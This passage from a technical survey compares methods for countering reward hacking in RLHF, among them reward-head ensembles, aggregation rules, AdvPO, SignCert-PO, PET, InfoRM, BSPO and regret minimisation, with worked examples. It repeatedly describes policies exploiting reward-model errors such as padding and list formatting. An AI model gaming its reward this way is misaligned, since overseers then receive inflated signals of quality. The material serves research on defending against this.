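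Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the shared network along with the heads. Their recipe could fail on a frozen network, because a penalised fit has a single solution, so heads fitted fully to the same pairs would end up identical whatever their starting values. To make the heads differ, a developer could fit each one to a different random sample of the pairs, or pull each one towards a different starting vector.

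Taking the lowest score means choosing the least favourable head for each response from a short list. AdvPO instead searches a continuous region of heads and uses one head for the whole policy. With three heads, taking the lowest score is equivalent to searching the whole triangle between them, because no weighted average of the heads can give a lower score than the lowest of the three. But that triangle spans only two of the embedding's 2,048 dimensions, whereas AdvPO's region has some width in every direction. If the embeddings of two responses differ only at right angles to the triangle, all three heads give the same score difference between them.

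Ensembles and AdvPO measure uncertainty in closely related ways. If an ensemble's heads have covariance matrix S, their scores for a response with embedding e have variance eᵀSe. AdvPO's squared uncertainty is b²eᵀM⁻¹e, where M summarises the embeddings in the preference data. The two agree, up to a constant factor, when S is proportional to M⁻¹. Heads fitted to random samples of the pairs would instead have a covariance roughly proportional to H⁻¹, where H is the matrix in the Bayesian alternative that Ono and colleagues describe. A large ensemble of this kind would therefore not understate uncertainty, as AdvPO does, about features that don't differ within pairs.

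### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose three heads, (1, 0.5), (1.1, 0) and (0.9, 1), score the responses in the running example, where the correct order is C, A, B. Mean aggregation averages the scores, worst-case aggregation takes the lowest, and variance-penalised aggregation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last column uses a multiple of 1.

| Response | Scores from the three heads | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
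|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound and plain | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B, weak and padded | 1.1, 0.44, 1.76 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| C, long and useful | 1.3, 0.88, 1.72 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Averaging does not change the ranking here, so B still beats A. When the heads share one network, the mean score is the score from the average head, (1, 0.5), so a single edited head can reproduce it. Averaging complete reward models is different because each has its own embedding.

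Ranking by the lowest score puts B last but also C just below A. The variance penalty gives the correct order for any multiple between about 0.24 and 1.8. With a smaller multiple, B still ranks above A, and with a larger one, C falls below A.

Neither of these two rules is equivalent to a single new head. The variance penalty is quadratic in the embedding, so it can turn a linear score into a curved one. If the average weight on length is 1 and the penalty is half the squared length, the earlier answers with length coordinates of 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 0.5 and 0. However, the position of the peak depends on how much the heads disagree about length, so it would match the length that people prefer only by luck.

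### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution p over possible rewards for each response. An adversary may choose a different distribution Q, but has to pay for moving away from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

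min over Q of: mean of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The best Q shifts probability towards low rewards, in proportion to p(r)e^(−r/β). Substituting this into the expression gives

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over p. When β is very large, moving away from p costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest possible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

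μ − σ²/(2β)

so the variance penalty needs no separate setting once β is fixed.

For other distributions, this last expression is only an approximation and can be very inaccurate. For example, if eight of an ensemble's ten members score a response at 3 and the other two score it at −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Full formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
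| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 0.25, the approximation falls far below −1, the lowest score that any member gave. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles because a few scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution. A few scores also give a poor estimate of the variance. With five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of that estimate is about 71% of the true variance, and with three members it is 100%.

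The best choice of β is also unclear. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the KL coefficient, though they acknowledge that the two have different roles. Zhang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in their tests with human preferences. With that value, the approximation would subtract ten times the variance, and the full formula would come close to worst-case aggregation. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments in their main text, so it offers no evidence that this default works better than a tuned penalty.

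Uncertainty alone does not imply that a reward should be lowered. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning. This formula raises the reward of uncertain responses, by σ²/(2β) if the reward is normally distributed. The argument for lowering it has to come from reward hacking, in which optimisation selects responses that the reward model overrates.

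### Errors that heads on one network share

Let w* be the best head that anyone could put on a given network, and let q be a response's correct reward. The error of head i is then

wᵢ · e − q = (wᵢ − w*) · e + (w* · e − q)

The first term varies between heads, so it can cause disagreement. The second is the error that remains even with the best head, and it is the same for every head on the network. For example, if a real citation and an invented one have the same embedding, every head will give the two answers equal scores, so the ensemble won't show any disagreement about which is better. AdvPO and SignCert-PO can't detect this error either.

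Separate reward models can disagree about the second term because each has its own embedding. A network that learned about the cited case in pretraining might separate the two answers. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times gives less variety, since every copy starts with the same representations. This may be why three heads did as well as three complete reward models built from the same pretrained network in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues.

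Early studies of ensembles support this. Coste and colleagues tested all three aggregation rules with a gold model. For best-of-n sampling, the two conservative rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation. Under PPO, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds to ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The separately pretrained ensembles led to better policies, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Some errors came from patterns in the preference data that every member had learned. For example, policies trained for helpfulness wrote more and more of their answers as lists.

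Gleave and Irving (2022) had found, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, that disagreement in such an ensemble was only weakly related to a reward model's errors. Using that disagreement to choose which pairs people should label worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

### How much do extra judges add?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the shared error more precisely. Suppose J reward models each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

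σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

This is the variance that J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would give, so that number is the ensemble's effective size. In an experiment with four models from different families, the effective size was about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

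Disagreement depends on the part of the error that the models don't share. Its expected size is proportional to σ²(1 − ρ), so it falls to zero as the errors become identical. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the models are all correct or that they are all wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. If every model gives lists an extra point, the scores are the same whether lists really are a point better or every model overrates them. Distinguishing the cases requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an exact check of the answer.

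The error that an ensemble's models share grows under best-of-n selection. If the errors have thin enough tails, the winning response's average score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n), apart from a constant for each prompt, where v limits the spread of the mean error. Going from 2 samples to 32 multiplies this bound by 2.2. If v is inversely proportional to the ensemble's effective size, four models with an effective size of 1.5 lower the bound by 18% compared with a single model, and four independent models halve it.

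The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic because Afrin and Shihab calculated it against another learned reward model, which makes its own mistakes. Independent noise in that model looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two such reference models can correct for this if their errors are independent, but independence is hard to establish. The two they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

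A separate experiment compared rules for combining reward models' scores on problems with known answers. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems in grade-school maths, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the lowest score, the variance penalty or weights based on the errors' covariance gave 10.8% in each case, which is one more problem solved. The best single reward model gave 7.5%, but its difference from the mean could also be chance.

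Using all five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how far the winning scores overstated quality. But the language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the choice of rule for combining their scores could not change accuracy much, and no policy was trained against the ensemble. A developer should probably look for reward models with different errors before working on the formula for combining them.

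### Pessimism about each response or the whole policy

Most ensemble methods lower each response's reward separately, unlike AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches in their Lemma 4.2. In the version without reference responses, it amounts to the inequality

b√(ēᵀM⁻¹ē) ≤ mean of b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where ē is the policy's mean embedding. The left side is AdvPO's penalty on the policy's average reward, and the right side is the average of the separate penalties. The inequality follows from the triangle inequality, since a sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together. With references, the embeddings are differences from the reference embeddings.

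Let M be the identity matrix and b = 1, and suppose a policy produces responses with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. If the penalty is computed separately for each response, it is 1 for both, so the average is 1. AdvPO computes its penalty from the mean embedding, which is (0, 0), so its penalty is zero.

This helps if the error lies in a single head. If the head's weight on the second coordinate is 0.5 too high, the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 and underrates the other by 0.5, so the policy's average reward is still correct. A penalty on each response would discourage both, even if one were a suitably detailed proof and the other a suitably short reply.

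But errors that don't come from a single head may not cancel. If people dislike both overlong and overly terse answers, the reward model may overrate both responses, and AdvPO would not penalise the policy's average. Penalising each response separately would at least lower both rewards. If both responses answer the same prompt, a head that gives the second coordinate a positive weight reinforces (0, 1) over (0, −1), even though the confidence region may include heads that would do the opposite. AdvPO starts to counteract this only once the policy's mean has moved.

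AdvPO can respond abruptly to a small imbalance in what the policy writes, because it always applies its correction at full strength. If the policy writes (0, 1) 51% of the time and (0, −1) the rest, the mean is (0, 0.02), and AdvPO's penalty on the average reward is only 0.02. But the correction lowers the reward for (0, 1) by 1 and raises the reward for (0, −1) by 1.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the lemma as showing that AdvPO is more effective than separate penalties, but the lemma compares only the sizes of the penalties. A smaller penalty helps if separate penalties are too conservative, and does harm if the reward model's errors are worse than the confidence region allows.

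### SignCert-PO's objection to a shared adversary

Ono and colleagues base their objection to a shared adversary on a simpler version of AdvPO, in which the head can move by ε in any direction and there are no references. The worst head lowers the policy's average reward by ε|ē|, and each response's reward falls by

ε(ē · e)/|ē|

The penalty on a response depends on its component along ē, not on how easily its advantage would change sign. A response that the reward model ranks correctly by a wide margin could therefore lose more than one whose ranking is doubtful. Ono and colleagues write that reliable and unreliable responses receive the same penalty, but this is true only if the two have the same component along ē.

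Looking for the worst case of a group's total advantage wouldn't help, because that total is zero under any linear head. This is another reason SignCert-PO uses a separate adversary for each response.

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that separate adversaries are more conservative than necessary, since the reward model can't be wrong in all those ways at once. They describe a middle course, in which an adversary reduces the combined advantage of the reinforced responses and raises that of the suppressed ones. They leave it to future work because it seems to require a joint optimisation over the group. With a linear head, however, the solution is short. Let D be the sum of e − ē, with ē now the group's mean embedding, over the responses with positive advantages. The same sum over the responses with negative advantages is −D, so one head is the worst for both groups:

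w′ = w − εD/|D|

This is a directional correction with a new direction for each prompt. In the running example, only C has a positive advantage, so D = (0.067, 0.2). At ε = 0.1, the new head is about (0.968, 0.405).

| Response | Original advantage | SignCert-PO | One adversary for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound and plain | −0.133 | −0.049 | −0.066 |
| B, weak and padded | −0.033 | +0.035 | −0.080 |
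| C, long and useful | +0.167 | +0.146 | +0.146 |

The group adversary ranks the responses correctly, while SignCert-PO reinforces B. We can't tell from one small example which would train a better language model, but the group version would be easy to test because it needs only the head and the embeddings that SignCert-PO already uses.

### Retraining the reward model to be pessimistic

Other conservative methods go beyond the reward head. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrains the whole reward network. From a set of responses to each prompt, 64 in the main experiments, the reward model picks the one it scores highest. PET then adjusts the network to minimise

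(reward of the picked responses − reward of reference responses) + β · preference loss

Here β weights the usual loss on the preference pairs and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first term lowers the reward of whatever currently scores highest. The second keeps the reward model from losing the human preferences it has learned in the process.

Applied only to the head, PET would closely resemble AdvPO. Write the new head as w − v and let g be the mean embedding of the picked responses minus that of the references. Near the original head, the preference loss rises by about ½vᵀHv, so the best correction is

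v ≈ H⁻¹g/β

AdvPO's correction is proportional to M⁻¹g. PET's correction would shrink to zero as the picked responses approached the references, so it would not change abruptly when g is small, as AdvPO's does.

The experiments used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for summarisation. The table shows how often a judge preferred the policy's summary to a human one.

| PPO trained on | Win rate with KL penalty (%) | Win rate without KL penalty (%) | KL divergence without penalty |
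|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 40.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET reward model | 36.0 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that usually follows when a developer drops the KL penalty, but it scored only 0.6 points higher than the best result with the original reward model. The gain was larger when the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3 on that task and the best alternative scored 95.0, according to a classifier that also supplied the training labels.

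The method also has a theoretical guarantee, but only for policies whose responses are similar enough to the preference data. The guarantee also assumes that some setting of the reward network's parameters reproduces the true reward. If the network can't represent a flaw, this assumption fails, and a new head can't correct the flaw.

### Keeping the policy near familiar responses

InfoRM, from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), trains the reward model with an information bottleneck. The network has to compress each response into a short latent vector that keeps what is needed to predict preferences and discards the rest. Responses from overoptimised policies tended to appear as outliers in this latent space. Miao and colleagues later turned this into a penalty on a response's distance from the SFT model's responses. The distance is

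√((z − m)ᵀC⁻¹(z − m))

where z is the response's latent vector, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' vectors. It has the same form as AdvPO's U, but it is measured from the average SFT response instead of from zero, and in a space that the bottleneck has already filtered. If the bottleneck discards length, a longer answer isn't an outlier, whereas an ordinary embedding may record length in detail.

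BSPO, the behaviour-supported method of Dai and colleagues, works on individual tokens. It trains a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below a threshold, such as one in 100,000. BSPO gives unsupported tokens a very low value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

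InfoRM and BSPO can both miss flaws that are common in the SFT model's answers. If many of those answers were padded and the reward model favours padding, a padded answer is neither an outlier for InfoRM nor unsupported for BSPO. Projecting out the padding direction could remove that reward. But the policy could still write strange text that scores highly for some other reason, which InfoRM's penalty or BSPO's threshold might discourage.

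### Worst-case regret

AdvPO maximises the lowest reward that a policy might get. Another option is to minimise the largest regret, the most a policy could fall short of the best alternative under the same reward. In the Wasserstein version, an adversary chooses a distribution of rewards within a set distance of the estimate, where the distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

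If no probability may move further than AdvPO's confidence region allows, the adversary simply picks the worst head in that region. For a policy that always gives response i, the largest regret is

max over j of: w · (eⱼ − eᵢ) + b√((eⱼ − eᵢ)ᵀM⁻¹(eⱼ − eᵢ))

Suppose a policy must choose one of the three responses in the running example, with M = diag(100, 1) and b = 1 as before.

| Response | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
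|---|---|---|
| A, sound and plain | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| B, weak and padded | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| C, long and useful | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Choosing by lowest reward favours A, which avoids the uncertain second coordinate, whereas choosing by largest regret favours C, the best response. A would give up a lot of reward if length turned out to be valuable, while C lies between the other two in length and can't fall far behind either. Regret depends on the difference between embeddings, so uncertainty that affects every option equally doesn't count against any of them. The result also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Without B, the largest regret for A would fall to 1.30. The developer can't include every alternative, because a language model has far too many possible responses to list.

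### Memory, data and combining the methods

| Method | What it changes | Data needed beyond the policy's responses | Extra memory while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several heads | How the embedding becomes a score | Preference pairs | One vector per extra head |
| Several reward models | The whole reward | Preference pairs | A network per extra model |
| AdvPO | The head, for all responses at once | Preference pairs and reference responses | One matrix |
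| SignCert-PO | Each response's weight in the update | None | Almost none |
| PET | The reward network, before reinforcement learning | Preference pairs and reference responses | None |
| InfoRM with its distance penalty | The reward network, and a penalty on outliers | Preference pairs and SFT responses | A mean and a covariance matrix |
| BSPO | The value of unsupported tokens | The reward model's training responses | A next-token predictor |
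| Worst-case regret | The policy's objective | A region or distribution of plausible rewards | Depends on how many alternatives it compares |

Ensembles of complete reward models need much more memory than methods that reuse one model's embedding. A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so two extra models add 28 gigabytes. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, AdvPO's matrix takes about 67 megabytes, and two extra heads take a few kilobytes. Ensembles of LoRA adapters need less memory than ensembles of complete models, but Zhang and colleagues point out that every adapter still has to score every response, which takes time.

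SignCert-PO and corrections along a known direction work without the reward model's training data, but most of the other methods need it.

A directional correction can be combined with any of these methods, but the order matters. With several heads, the developer should project the direction out of each one. At full strength, this removes the heads' disagreement along that direction, so no uncertainty penalty applies along it either.

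AdvPO could undo the correction. Suppose a developer has removed padding from the head in the running example, leaving (1, 0), and then runs AdvPO with the original confidence region. If the policy's answers have less padding than the references, with g = (0.3, −0.4), AdvPO changes the head to about (0.993, 0.997). The head now rewards padding about twice as much as it did before the correction. The developer can prevent this by projecting the removed direction out of the embeddings before calculating both M and g. AdvPO's objective then no longer favors putting weight on that direction.

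SignCert-PO should also use the projected embeddings. If the developer edits only the head, a heavily padded response will still be far from the group's mean embedding, and its advantage will seem less reliable than it is.

PET and InfoRM change the embedding, so a direction estimated on the original network may no longer represent the same flaw. The developer has to run the example pairs through the new network and estimate the direction again. BSPO's threshold doesn't depend on the reward head, so it can stay the same when a developer switches to the edited head.
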